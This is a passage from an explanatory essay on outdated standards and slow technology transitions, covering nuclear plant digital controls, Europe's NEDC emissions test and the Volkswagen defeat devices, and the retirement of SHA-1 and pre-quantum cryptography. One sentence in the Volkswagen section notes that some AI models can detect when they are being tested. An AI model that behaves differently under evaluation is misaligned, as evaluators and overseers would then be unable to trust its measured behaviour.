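Duke wanted to replace 1970s-era analogue controls at Oconee, partly because manufacturers had stopped supporting them. The formal review required 142 document submissions, Nuclear Engineering International reported, and licensing took more than five years, including work before the 2008 application. Duke was also seeking approval for new fire-protection rules, and handling both at once was harder than it had expected, according to a magazine of the American Nuclear Society. The supplier, Areva, converted the first reactor in June 2011 and the last in December 2013. An NRC spokesman told POWER, for its *Note on the Oconee Top Plant*, that this was the first complete, integrated digital system of its kind at a US commercial plant.

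Diablo Canyon, in California, shows that the approval process can slow a change from one digital system to another. The plant already had a digital protection system, Eagle 21, from the mid-1990s. The NRC's *Diablo Canyon Power Plant, Units 1 and 2* (2016) describes the replacement that Pacific Gas and Electric proposed, which combined microprocessor-based technology with programmable logic chips. In 2013 the plant's independent safety committee called the replacement prudent and expected approval by the end of 2014. Approval came two years later than expected, six months after the company had announced that it would close the plant by 2025, and the company cancelled the project.

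After California decided to keep the plant open, the company reconsidered replacing Eagle 21 in 2023 but chose to keep it. Westinghouse, the manufacturer, had resumed making spare parts and offered a service contract, while the replacement was "first of a kind" and might fail early. Budnitz, Wardell and McWhorter (2023), in *Report on Fact-Finding Meeting with DCPP*, considered this satisfactory. In the same equipment review, the company decided to replace its control-rod position indicator because the newer version had worked well at other plants. It is sensible for an owner to prefer proven equipment, but new equipment cannot be proven in use if every owner waits for another to install it first.

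The Department of Energy has tried to solve this problem by supporting Limerick as a demonstration. The project will replace the analogue controls for shutdown, emergency cooling and several related functions with a single digital system. Constellation (2026) puts the cost of the whole modernisation of the two reactors at $167 million. Constellation sent the NRC 30 supplements to its application, one of which replaced the entire original because the company had put confidential material in the public version.

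Design and manufacturing, as well as the NRC's review, delayed the system. Constellation's *Supplement to License Amendment Request to Revise the Licensing and Design Basis* (2024) says the company first planned to install it in April 2024. Constellation moved the first installation to April 2025, at the other reactor, because the supplier needed more rounds of design work. New design problems and the manufacturing schedule then pushed it to April 2026. The NRC had not approved the system by either of the first two dates, so a finished system would also have had to wait, but faster approval alone would not have made installation possible on those dates.

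NRC inspectors were still observing tests of the software in December 2025. Bollock (2026), in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report of Westinghouse Electric Company No. 99900404/2025-201*, reported no violations and closed two earlier findings about the supplier's quality controls.

Limerick's digital protection system was approved on 2 January 2026 but was not installed that April. Constellation (2026) lists cooling-tower upgrades and generator parts among its work during Unit 1's spring shutdown, but not the protection system. Constellation's *Limerick Request to Adopt Risk-Informed Completion Times for Digital PPS TS* (2026) gives spring 2027 as the installation date for Unit 2, and a July filing still described installation at both reactors as a future event. Unit 1 refuels about every 24 months, so its next regular opportunity for installation is probably in 2028.

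The presentation also shows that an owner can lose existing permissions by modernising. Since 2020, Limerick has been able to keep running longer with certain equipment out of service if a risk calculation supports it. Constellation left this option out of its application for the new controls to simplify the review. It now has to apply again for the same option on the digital system, and it wants an answer by the end of March 2027.

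### Changes to the rules

The NRC has tried to make approval easier. In 2016 its commissioners approved a plan to modernise the rules for digital controls, and NRC staff then issued simpler guidance for systems that matter less to safety. A revised review process also lets the agency approve a protection system based on its design, before the supplier has finished building and testing it. The agency then uses inspections and licence conditions to oversee the remaining work. It approved Limerick's new system this way in *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), which requires Constellation to complete earthquake, environmental and electromagnetic tests of critical components before it restarts Unit 1 with the system.

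The commissioners took longer to revisit their policy on common-cause failure. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) asked them to let applicants use risk calculations to show how much diversity a design needs. Under the proposal, some designs might not need a separate automatic backup, and applicants could still follow the old route. The commissioners decided on the proposal in May 2023, thirty years after the original policy.

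*Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024) says that regulatory barriers historically "largely precluded" modernising the most important safety controls, but that the NRC and industry had largely removed those barriers by the time it was written. This claim comes from the programme sponsoring the Limerick project, and the evidence so far is mixed. Limerick's review took longer than Oconee's formal review, although the Limerick project is larger and its design kept changing.

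Further reform is under way. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and set fixed deadlines for its decisions, including those on licence amendments. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 also requires the agency to work more efficiently. Limerick's owner applied before either measure, so the plant's approval is weak evidence that they work. A deadline would make the wait more predictable, but owners would still have to prove new designs safe.

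### Digital protection in other countries

France began using computers for reactor protection at Paluel in 1984. Britain did so at Sizewell B, which opened in 1995, and South Korea at Ulchin 5 and 6 in the mid-2000s. Regulators in several countries had therefore accepted the technology long before most American owners considered it.

Regulators also worried about software. Sizewell B has a second protection system that uses magnetic logic instead of software, in case the computers fail. In 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly objected that the controls of a new French reactor design, the EPR, linked safety systems too closely with ordinary ones.

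These were all new plants, however. A new reactor needs a licence whether its controls are analogue or digital, so choosing digital adds only part of the cost of approval. The owner of an old plant can avoid that cost by keeping its existing controls. The American record fits this explanation. The two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024 with digital protection, under the same regulator as the country's older plants. The main obstacle in the United States seems to have been the extra cost and uncertainty of getting changes approved at plants that were already licensed, more than the technology or an unusually strict view of software.

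### Whether the caution was justified

Keeping analogue safety controls was probably reasonable in the 1990s. Turkey Point had shown that software failure was a real danger, and the 1997 study found no accepted substitute for diversity. No US power reactor has had an accident because an ageing analogue protection system failed to shut it down. Replacing a working system would have added a new risk, as well as the danger of the changeover, for a safety benefit that was hard to measure.

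The argument for keeping analogue controls weakened as the industry gained experience with digital ones. By 2022, French plants had used digital protection for almost four decades and Oconee for eleven years. Spare parts had become a serious enough problem at Oconee for Duke to go through the whole process of switching to digital. At Diablo Canyon, a manufacturer solved the same problem by restarting production, but plant owners can't count on that. The known effects of delay are mostly extra maintenance and expense, and there is little evidence that it made reactors less safe. The delay has not been shown to meet Liebowitz and Margolis's standard for harmful lock-in.

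Delay also weakens the financial case for replacement. Limerick Unit 1's licence runs until October 2044. Unless the NRC extends it again, a system installed in April 2024 would have had about twenty and a half years of use, but one installed in spring 2028 would have about sixteen and a half. The owner pays much the same price for fewer years of benefit, and each postponement makes it more reasonable to keep the old controls until the plant closes.

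## Europe's car emissions test: a measurement that outlived its accuracy

The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) was the laboratory test that every new car model had to pass before going on sale in the European Union, until a successor began to replace it in 2017. It measured exhaust pollutants, carbon dioxide (CO2) and fuel consumption. Laboratories could have kept running it indefinitely because, unlike air traffic radios or reactor controls, it did not depend on scarce parts. But its results matched cars' performance on the road less and less. By the mid-2010s, new cars used about 40 percent more fuel than their official figures, and many diesels emitted several times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm the lungs.

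### How the test worked

The urban part of the test began in 1960s Paris, where French engineers drove two cars along a north-south and an east-west route, recording engine speed, gear changes and braking. *Vehicle Driving Patterns and Measurement Methods for Energy and Emissions Assessment* (Watson, 1978) describes how a French testing organisation condensed the recordings into a short cycle, which a United Nations working group revised after studying driving in ten European cities. The official cycle of 1970 was gentler than Paris traffic. Cars in Paris had spent 54 percent of their time speeding up or slowing down and 13 percent at a steady speed, compared with about 40 and 29 percent in the official cycle.

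The test's top speed was only 50 km/h. *Actual Driving Conditions in Europe* (Richter, 1989) reported that a car with a small engine used just 13 percent of the engine's operating range during the test. Regulators added a faster segment in 1990 to represent country roads and motorways, and last revised the test in 1997.

Before the test, technicians left the car at 20 to 30°C for at least six hours. They then put its driven wheels on rollers set to match the resistance from air and tyre friction on a road. A driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds, with four identical urban segments and then a faster one, while instruments sampled the exhaust. According to *Emission Test Cycles* on the technical reference site DieselNet, the test lasted 1,180 seconds, and the car stood still for 267 of them. Even at the cycle's hardest acceleration, a car would take about 27 seconds to reach 100 km/h.

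The fixed pattern let regulators compare cars. It also meant manufacturers knew what their cars would have to do in every second of the test.

More and more money came to depend on the test result. In 2009 the EU added CO2 targets to its existing limits on pollutants. New cars had to average 130 grams per kilometre by 2015, and manufacturers that missed their targets faced financial penalties. Many governments based car taxes on the official CO2 figure, and showroom labels listed fuel consumption from the same test.

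### The gap between laboratory and road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, began comparing official figures with drivers' own records in 2012. Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From laboratory to road*, combined 15 sources covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. They included fuel-card records from company fleets, magazine test drives and websites where owners log every fill-up. The researchers calculated

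gap = (road value − official value) / official value.

The estimate averages private and company cars separately and gives each group equal weight, because each makes up about half of new-car sales. The gap rose from 8 percent for new cars in 2001 to 40 percent in 2016, and was 39 percent in 2017.

Owners who log their fuel are not a random sample, but Tietge and colleagues argue that this bias would stay roughly constant and so could not produce a rising trend. All 15 sources showed an increase, and results from the largest German website matched those from a survey designed to represent the German population. The exact size of the gap depends on the sample, but a later ICCT analysis that uses only the German website also shows it rising, from 4 percent in 2001 to a peak of about 37 percent in 2016.

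Between 2001 and 2017, the official average emissions of new cars fell from 170 to 119 grams of CO2 per kilometre, but estimated average emissions on the road fell only from 182 to 163 grams. Nearly two-thirds of the official improvement therefore did not occur in real driving. The ICCT estimated that the average buyer spent about €400 a year more on fuel than expected because of the gap. Another study estimated that the gap cost 11 European countries about €10 billion in tax revenue in 2016.

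### Why cars did better in the laboratory

Part of the gap arose because the test had not been updated to reflect changes in cars and driving. Technicians ran it with air conditioning and entertainment systems off, although nearly every new car now had them. Stop-start systems, which switch off the engine when a car halts, did unusually well because the car stood still for more than a fifth of the test.

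Manufacturers' use of the test's tolerances contributed more to the gap than changes in driving did. Manufacturers supplied the figures for how strongly the rollers should resist the wheels, and independent laboratories measured higher values. One study attributed more than a third of the gap to these figures. Another attributed more than half to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory. For example, the rules let a car run slightly below the set speed and let its maker declare a CO2 value up to 4 percent below the measured one. The two estimates may overlap, so they can't simply be added, but they leave a fairly small share for changes in driving.

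The timing also suggests that manufacturers were responsible. Tietge and colleagues found that the gap tended to jump when a manufacturer launched a redesigned model, a date on which drivers do not change their habits. The gap stopped growing after 2015, when manufacturers had already met their CO2 target and the next one was years away. They may also have run out of tolerances to use, and sales of diesels, which had larger gaps, were falling.

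Much of this was legal, and a manufacturer that avoided it would have needed expensive engineering to reach a target that its competitors could meet partly by preparing their cars for the test. As with the hundred users of an old system in the earlier example, no company could gain by changing alone.

### Volkswagen and software that recognised the test

Some manufacturers went further and broke the law by using defeat devices. A defeat device is any part of a car's design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and weakens the emission controls in normal driving. Diesel makers have a reason to use one because cleaning NOx from the exhaust can require more expensive parts, extra fuel or a fluid that owners have to refill. Software can recognise a laboratory test fairly easily, since the car follows a known pattern of speeds while its steering wheel stays still. Some AI models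 can also detect when they are being tested.

In May 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, reported that two Volkswagen diesels emitted up to 35 times as much NOx on the road as US standards allowed. American regulators opened an investigation. That December, Volkswagen said it had found the cause and began a voluntary recall of nearly 500,000 cars, but Californian officials retested the cars and were not satisfied. On 3 September 2015, company executives admitted that the cars contained software to lower their emissions during official tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency made the case public on 18 September. Volkswagen had used the software in 11 million diesels, according to Gardner Web's *Report Cites Lax Oversight, Delays in European Emission Rules*.

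The scandal was about NOx, so it explains little of the gap in fuel use. It does not fully explain high NOx emissions either. Gieseke and Gerbrandy (2017) concluded that the vast majority of diesels emitted far more NOx on the road than in the test, in their *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* for a European Parliament committee. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had measured average NOx emissions of two to four times the limit.

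The line between legal tuning and cheating was also unclear. European law banned defeat devices but allowed exceptions, for instance to protect the engine from damage. Some manufacturers relied on that exception to weaken the NOx controls whenever the air was much colder or warmer than in the laboratory. In April 2012, the Joint Research Centre found that a diesel car it was testing met the limits only between 20 and 30°C. Much of Europe is colder than that for most of the year. A Commission official replied by email that this was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating", meaning that the manufacturer had designed the car around the test.

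Nobody investigated the high road emissions as possible fraud. In 1995 American regulators had caught General Motors using defeat devices in 470,000 Cadillacs, and in 1998 they had caught seven makers of lorry engines using them too. Yet no European authority searched for the devices before September 2015, and none used a second test when approving a car. Most experts thought the NEDC's known faults were enough to explain the emissions. An outdated test can therefore hide cheating, because people can attribute suspicious results to the test's faults.

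### Why known faults did not bring faster change

Engineers had doubted the test for decades. Volkswagen's 1977 notes on the European urban cycle, which Watson reproduces, describe its NOx measurement as "dubious". By 2004 or 2005, the Commission and national authorities knew that diesels emitted much more on the road than in the laboratory.

Lawmakers were then preparing new pollution limits. Their priority was to cut diesel soot, which causes cancer, and they decided not to wait for a better test. The 2007 law set stricter limits but kept the old test, and it required the Commission to review the test and adapt it if it no longer reflected real driving. This was a reasonable compromise, but the law set no deadline for adapting the test.

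The new laboratory test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), took almost ten years to go from planning to legal requirement. Governments negotiated it through the United Nations because a common test could spare manufacturers from repeating tests for each market. In November 2007, a UN forum set up a group to plan the test, and the forum adopted the first version in March 2014. The EU required it for new models from September 2017 and for all new cars a year later.

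Road testing needed no worldwide agreement, but it was also delayed. Technicians attach portable instruments to a car's exhaust and drive it in ordinary traffic, so the car's software has no fixed pattern to recognise. The Joint Research Centre began testing cars this way in 2007 and concluded in November 2010 that the method was good enough for regulation. Gieseke and Gerbrandy describe what happened next.

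| Step | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a method | February 2012 | February 2013 |
| Finish drafting the rules | September 2013 | First of four parts finished November 2014 |
| Apply NOx limits on the road to new models | 2014 | September 2017, at 2.1 times the limit |

The inquiry concluded that technical problems explained only part of the delay. Early portable instruments were inaccurate, and engineers needed time to make results repeatable. But industry representatives also kept reopening questions that the working group had settled. At three of the group's meetings in 2016, 21 to 23 of the 43 to 47 participants came from car manufacturers and another 9 to 12 from the rest of the industry. The Commission had too few technical experts of its own to do without them, and most national governments sent nobody. In March 2015, six governments, including those of Italy,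 Spain and France, delayed the first vote. After the 2008 financial crisis, officials were also reluctant to burden the industry.

Within the European Commission, one department wrote emission standards for cars, while the environment department handled air quality. In the United States, a single agency does both jobs. In November 2014, the head of the environment department complained to his counterpart that action had "been postponed several times".

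Manufacturers had also built their products around the old test. The Commission expected diesels would need a significant redesign to meet the limits in normal driving, and in 2012 it proposed giving manufacturers three extra years. Australia had faced a similar choice in the 1970s. Its test used a speed pattern from Los Angeles, which did not match driving in Sydney or Melbourne. Watson still recommended keeping it if possible and improving the calculations around it, because the industry had committed so much to it.

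The governments voted on the road limits on 28 October 2015, less than six weeks after the Volkswagen case became public. They agreed to let new models emit 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre on the road from 2017 and 120 from 2020, although the legal limit was 80. Portable instruments need some margin for error, which the Commission put at about 19 percent on average and about 30 percent at most. That would have justified a road limit of 95 to 104 milligrams. The rest of the margin let manufacturers keep using weaker controls.

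Of the cases so far, this delay comes closest to the harmful lock-in that Liebowitz and Margolis thought was rare. Officials knew of a workable replacement from late 2010, and most experts told the inquiry that cars could meet the limits on the road with existing technology. Nitrogen dioxide pollution contributed to about 72,000 premature deaths in the EU in 2012. Cars caused only part of that pollution, and nobody can say exactly how much of it earlier road tests would have prevented. But the known benefits were large, and the main cost was better exhaust equipment, which manufacturers already fitted to diesels for the stricter American market. The inquiry found that the Commission's failure to update the test in time was maladministration.

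### Translating the old targets

The new laboratory test, the WLTP, complicated the CO2 targets, which up to 2020 were based on NEDC results. The same car usually emits more CO2 on the WLTP, which is faster and less gentle. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024) used a conversion factor of 1.21, so a car with an official value of 100 grams on the old test would get 121 on the new one. Switching tests while keeping the 130-gram target would therefore have had the same effect as cutting the target to about 107 grams on the old test.

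New cars therefore had two CO2 values for several years. Manufacturers measured the WLTP value, and regulators used an NEDC equivalent, usually from a computer simulation, to check whether cars met the old targets. From 2021, the targets used WLTP values.

Translation keeps a change of test from becoming a hidden change of target, but it can also reward past gaming. Suppose the old target is 100 grams and two manufacturers' cars both average 120 on the new test. The first prepared its cars carefully for the old test and averaged 95 there, while the second averaged 105. If regulators multiply the old target by the ratio of each manufacturer's two results, as the EU did for 2021, the first gets a new target of

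100 × 120/95 = 126 grams,

and the second gets

100 × 120/105 = 114 grams.

The manufacturer that made more use of the old tolerances gets the easier target. When later targets are percentage cuts from a starting value on the new test, manufacturers also have an incentive to make that value look high. Regulators can limit this by measuring the starting value themselves or by rejecting declared figures above the measured one.

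### Whether the new test is ageing too

CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported that ICCT researchers expected the WLTP to cut the gap roughly in half but warned that it had new loopholes. The EU can now check this with much better data, because since 2021 new cars with engines have had to carry meters that record their fuel use and distance. Garages and manufacturers collect the readings, and the European Environment Agency publishes them.

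*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) analysed the latest available of these official data, covering about 8 million cars. This table shows how far CO2 emissions on the road exceeded the WLTP value.

| Year of registration | Petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids | Plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

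The forecast was about right for ordinary cars. The first official estimates, based on far fewer cars, were somewhat worse for petrol models, at 23.7 percent, and were 18.1 percent for diesels, according to Autocar's *Report finds WLTP hugely over-estimates car fuel economy*.

The carmakers' association ACEA had objected to the ICCT's earlier work because it relied on drivers' reports. In *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, a story republished by e-mc2.gr, ACEA argued that only the on-board meters were an official source. The meters have since shown a gap of 18 to 19 percent, larger than the 11 to 12 percent from drivers' reports on the German website. That website has few company cars, which tend to use more fuel.

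An increase of one percentage point in two years is weak evidence that the WLTP is becoming less accurate. The 2023 figure covers only 13 percent of that year's new petrol and diesel cars, compared with 41 percent for 2021, and the sample may include too many expensive models. But the German website also shows a slow rise.

The plug-in hybrid figures are much worse. These cars run on a battery that owners can charge from the mains, and on an engine the rest of the time. Their official CO2 value depends on the utility factor, the share of driving that regulators assume the car does on electricity. If the car emits nothing on electricity, then

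road emissions / official emissions = (1 − actual electric share) / (1 − assumed electric share).

If regulators assume that 85 percent of driving is electric but the real share is 25 percent, emissions are five times the official value (0.75/0.15). That is about the average ratio for plug-in hybrids registered in 2023. Even perfect laboratory measurements of the engine would not correct this error, because it comes from an assumption about how often people plug in their cars.

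This error affects the climate targets. Between 2018 and 2023, the official average emissions of new cars with engines, including plug-in hybrids, fell by 16 percent. Díaz and colleagues estimate that these cars' average emissions on the road fell by 1 percent. Nearly all the real reduction in those years came from fully electric cars.

*ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (newmobility.news, 2026) reported that the EU changed the utility factor in 2025 to make it more realistic and plans another correction in 2027. Some carmakers want the corrections suspended or postponed, according to *Real-world fuel consumption of plug-in hybrids is 300% higher than official ratings* (The Driven, 2026). This time the disagreement is about a single number, which regulators can set using records from millions of cars.

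The German research project Ariadne (2025) suggested that regulators could use the meter data in place of test cycles. Because the meters record throughout a car's life, there would be no separate test for its software to detect. But the readings arrive only after people have bought the car, and they depend on how its owners drive. Manufacturers also build the meters and pass on much of the data, so regulators would have to check both. A laboratory test is still useful for comparing models before they go on sale, as long as its results are regularly corrected using measurements from real driving.

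EU law provides for such a correction. The Commission has until the end of 2026 to assess a mechanism that would adjust each manufacturer's CO2 results if the gap grows. Díaz and colleagues think the mechanism could start in 2027, but the planned start under the law is 2030, nine years after the first cars with meters went on sale.

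## Encryption standards: retiring a tool before it fails

Cryptographers expect their tools to weaken as computers get faster and mathematicians find better attacks. European lawmakers set no end date for their old emissions test, but the bodies behind encryption standards often announce end dates years in advance. The best-documented example is SHA-1, which once helped protect most secure websites against impostors.

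### What hashes and signatures do

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one letter of the message changes the hash completely, and nobody can reconstruct the message from its hash. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets encryption standards for federal agencies, published a hash function called SHA-1 in 1995.

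A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has altered it. The signer uses a secret key to sign the message's hash, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. Secure websites depend on these signatures. A site sends the browser a certificate, which states that a public key belongs to it and carries the signature of a company called a certificate authority. The browser hashes the certificate and checks that the signature matches the hash.

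A collision, in which two messages have the same hash, is dangerous because a signature on one is also valid for the other. An attacker could prepare two certificates with the same hash, one for a harmless site and one for a bank. The attacker could then persuade an authority to sign the first, copy the signature to the second, and pose as the bank.

Collisions must exist, since there are more possible messages than hashes, so security depends on how hard they are to find. A SHA-1 hash has 160 bits, which allows 2¹⁶⁰ values. Among N messages there are about N²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2¹⁶⁰ chance of matching. Someone guessing at random should therefore find a collision after roughly 2⁸⁰ attempts, far more than any ordinary computer can make. Cryptographers consider the function broken, at least in theory, once they know a faster method.

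A bank can't protect its customers from a forged certificate by choosing a better hash function for its own, because the forged one would still use SHA-1. Customers are safe from this attack only when their browsers reject all SHA-1 certificates.

### From the first attack to the last permitted use

Researchers announced a serious attack on SHA-1 in 2005. The attack still took too much computing power to carry out, but in March 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures "as soon as practical" and to use its successors, the SHA-2 family, after 2010. In 2011 NIST formally deprecated SHA-1 for new signatures, meaning it discouraged a use it planned to forbid. The CA/Browser Forum, an industry group of browser makers and certificate authorities, also recommended moving away from SHA-1 that year.

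Most of the web carried on as before. Kurt Roeckx later wrote in a Mozilla mailing-list discussion, "I think everybody ignored this until around 2013".

In September 2014, Google pushed websites to stop using SHA-1 by announcing, in Chromium Blog's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (2014), that its Chrome browser would soon put a yellow triangle on the padlock of any site whose SHA-1 certificate remained valid into 2017. Later versions would replace the triangle with a blank icon and then a red cross, and extend the milder warnings to certificates that expired during 2016. Site owners could avoid the warnings by getting a new certificate, which they had to do every few years anyway. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, agreed with Google and Microsoft that certificate authorities should not issue SHA-1 certificates after 1 January 2016 and that browsers should not trust them after 1 January 2017.

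Some large certificate authorities objected. According to *Why Google is Hurrying the Web to Kill SHA-1*, they argued that there would be no practical attack until 2018, citing the cryptographer Jesse Walker's estimates that a collision would cost $2 million in 2012, $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. But an intelligence agency could already afford $2 million in 2012, and it would have had no reason to announce a successful attack.

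*Microsoft plans St Valentine's Day massacre for SHA‑1* (The Register, 2016) reported that Chrome and Firefox planned to cut off SHA-1 in January 2017, and Microsoft's browsers on 14 February. On 23 February, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues published the first practical collision in *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (2017). Mozilla had already been blocking SHA-1 for a growing share of Firefox users, and it extended the block to everyone the next day (*The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web*, 2017).

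| Warning | What followed | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First serious attack, 2005 | NIST tells agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures, March 2006 | About 1 year |
| NIST's notice, March 2006 | Its original deadline for federal signatures, end of 2010 | 4 years 9 months |
| First serious attack, 2005 | Chrome and Firefox begin refusing SHA-1 certificates, January 2017 | About 12 years |
| Chrome's schedule, September 2014 | The same refusal, January 2017 | 2 years 4 months |
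| First practical collision, February 2017 | NIST's final date for all uses, end of 2030 | 13 years 10 months |
| NIST's notice of the final date, December 2022 | The final date, end of 2030 | 8 years |

The last date is less alarming than it looks because SHA-1's remaining uses, such as deriving keys and checking messages between parties who share a secret, don't fail just because someone can find a collision. NIST decided to end these uses too because attacks on them had become more severe. It will still allow SHA-1 for reading or checking information protected before the deadline.

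NIST enforces its 2030 deadline for retiring SHA-1 through purchasing. Federal agencies can buy only encryption modules that have passed NIST's validation programme, and modules that still use SHA-1 after 2030 won't qualify. Because each module must be revalidated every five years, eight years' notice gives every manufacturer at least one routine renewal in which to replace SHA-1.

### The payment terminals

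Card terminals were harder to move off SHA-1 than websites. In February 2016 the payment processor Worldpay asked browser makers to permit nine new SHA-1 certificates, which more than 10,000 of its terminals needed. Markham (2016) wrote in *Proposed limited exception to SHA-1 issuance* that the company had failed, through an oversight, to renew the certificates before the deadline. Mozilla received the request less than two weeks before Worldpay needed an answer. It agreed on condition that the certificates were public and were used only to complete the change to SHA-2.

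Another processor, First Data, asked for an exception that autumn. *SHA-1 exception First Data* (Lamb, 2016) reports that the company had already postponed its own deadline once and that about 300,000 customers, a quarter of the total, had missed the new one too. First Data said it had updated everything it controlled, but other companies made, sold and maintained most of the terminals. Dean Coclin of Symantec, the certificate authority that had forwarded the request, described customers such as churches that take a terminal out of a drawer once a year for a festival, and most of them had never heard of First Data.

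Nick Lamb, who started the discussion, put more of the blame on First Data. Its notices were vague and left customers to work out whether they had a problem. First Data said its resellers had been able to test their products against SHA-2 certificates since November 2014, but the earliest such certificate Lamb could find for its test system dated from June 2016. Mozilla allowed SHA-1 certificates that expired by the end of the year (*SHA-1 exception request*, 2016). First Data asked for more time in December, and Mozilla refused.

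Card terminals don't browse the web, but they needed browser makers' permission for SHA-1 certificates because many device manufacturers had copied Mozilla's list of trusted authorities into their products and never updated it. To keep those devices working, an authority had to sign SHA-1 certificates under the same credentials that browsers trusted, and each signature gave attackers another possible way to attack browsers. Before allowing a certificate, browser makers inspected the exact text to be signed and imposed a waiting period so that they could run software that looks for signs of a prepared collision. This review was practical for nine certificates but would not have been for thousands.

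This is the technical interrelatedness that David found in typewriters and typists, but the browser makers had not chosen the connection and mostly learned of it when they tried to end it. Equipment that intercepts web traffic on company networks caused similar surprises. When Chrome dropped MD5, an older hash function, businesses and schools found that their network equipment still used it. Firefox had trouble with such equipment in January 2016, and Mozilla then ran an experiment to measure how common the problem was before trying again.

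### Designing for a change of algorithm

The web could replace SHA-1 because its protocols label their algorithms. Each certificate names the method used to sign it. At the start of a secure connection, the browser sends a list of the methods it supports, and the server picks one. Engineers call this algorithm agility, and it lets new software connect to old software. Server operators also used the lists to guess which visitors still needed a SHA-1 certificate. They sometimes guessed wrong because the lists didn't show every limitation of an old device.

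Because the browser and server negotiate which encryption method to use, an attacker who controls the connection can remove the strong methods from the browser's list, so that the server picks a weak one that both sides still accept. In 2015 researchers demonstrated such a downgrade attack, called Logjam, on servers that still allowed the deliberately weakened keys that US export rules required in the 1990s. The two sides can compare records of their negotiation afterwards, but an attacker who can break the weak method quickly enough can forge the comparison too. The surest remedy is to remove the old method, so a system that can add new algorithms also needs a date for dropping old ones.

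NIST had also published the first standard for SHA-1's successor, SHA-2, in 2002, three years before the attack on SHA-1. After the attack, it held a contest for another hash function, SHA-3, which it published in 2015 while telling agencies they didn't need to switch. SHA-3 is a backup in case SHA-2 weakens. European officials had no replacement ready when their emissions test stopped reflecting what cars emitted on the road.

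In contests to choose encryption standards, designers publish their proposals and everyone else tries to break them. *OFFICIAL COMMENT* (Lequesne and Tillich, 2018) presented an attack on a candidate called Edon-K. Its designer, Danilo Gligoroski, congratulated Lequesne and Tillich and withdrew the algorithm. He could think of ways to repair it, but he preferred reviewers to spend their time on other candidates. Withdrawing an algorithm is easy at this stage because nobody has installed it.

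None of this would have moved the web without companies able to refuse the old standard. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla made most of the desktop browsers, and site owners have an immediate reason to change when visitors cannot open their sites. The companies' joint deadline had the same effect as a government order in the earlier example of a hundred users who will not move alone. On the day of the collision, Google's Ryan Sleevi argued in *SHA-1 Collision Found* (2017) that the change had not come from a concentrated effort by the industry forum. Certificate authorities had less reason to push, since they would have inconvenienced site owners, who were their own customers.

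### Preparing for quantum computers

A much larger replacement is now under way. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main families of public-key methods, protect most secure connections and signatures. A large quantum computer could break both. *NIST PQC The Road Ahead* (Moody, 2023) notes that hash functions and ordinary ciphers would be weakened less. Nobody has built such a machine, but NIST called for replacement algorithms in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024.

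The hurry comes from attackers who can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. Suppose that data must stay secret for x years, that changing to new encryption takes y years, and that a capable quantum computer arrives in z years. Some data will be exposed while it is still sensitive if

x + y > z.

If an organisation needs its data to stay secret for ten years and finishes replacing its old encryption in 2035, a quantum computer built before 2045 could expose data that still has to be secret. Replacing digital signatures is less urgent, because an attacker can't forge one until the computer exists.

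According to the copy circulated by NAESB, an energy-industry standards body, NIST's draft timetable of November 2024 would deprecate signatures with weaker keys, such as 2,048-bit RSA, after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. Stronger keys would remain fully acceptable until the 2035 ban. When Moody (2024) announced the draft in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, the commenter Mike Gardiner found it odd that a method could be acceptable a few months before it was forbidden. He suggested deprecating everything in 2030 or 2033.

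The final version of *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) appeared on 27 October 2026. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), it deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve methods at all approved key sizes after 2030 and still bans them after 2035. In the earlier cases, officials moved most dates later when they revised them, but this revision made the timetable stricter.

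An executive order of June 2026 set earlier deadlines for the most sensitive federal systems, which must use quantum-resistant methods for key establishment by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. The order covers systems whose failure could have severe or catastrophic effects, and others that agencies designate as high-value assets. Agencies have some freedom in what they designate, according to the legal summary *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*. National security systems follow separate rules. Among other governments, Australia is aiming for 2030 and Canada for 2031 to 2035, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*.

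Organizations can still miss a published retirement date. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports NIST's estimate that adoption across existing technology could take 10 to 20 years. Counting from August 2024, that puts completion between 2034 and 2044, so meeting the 2035 ban would require nearly the fastest adoption in that range. In October 2026, GAO found that none of 24 large federal agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory practices it examined. Their shortcomings included incomplete inventories of the systems that needed changing.

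Many organisations will use hybrids, which combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. This is a form of parallel running, in which the old and new systems operate side by side until the new one has been shown to work. A hybrid guards against a hidden flaw in the new mathematics, but NIST warns that it adds complexity, cost and security risks.

### HAWK: withdrawn before anyone depended on it

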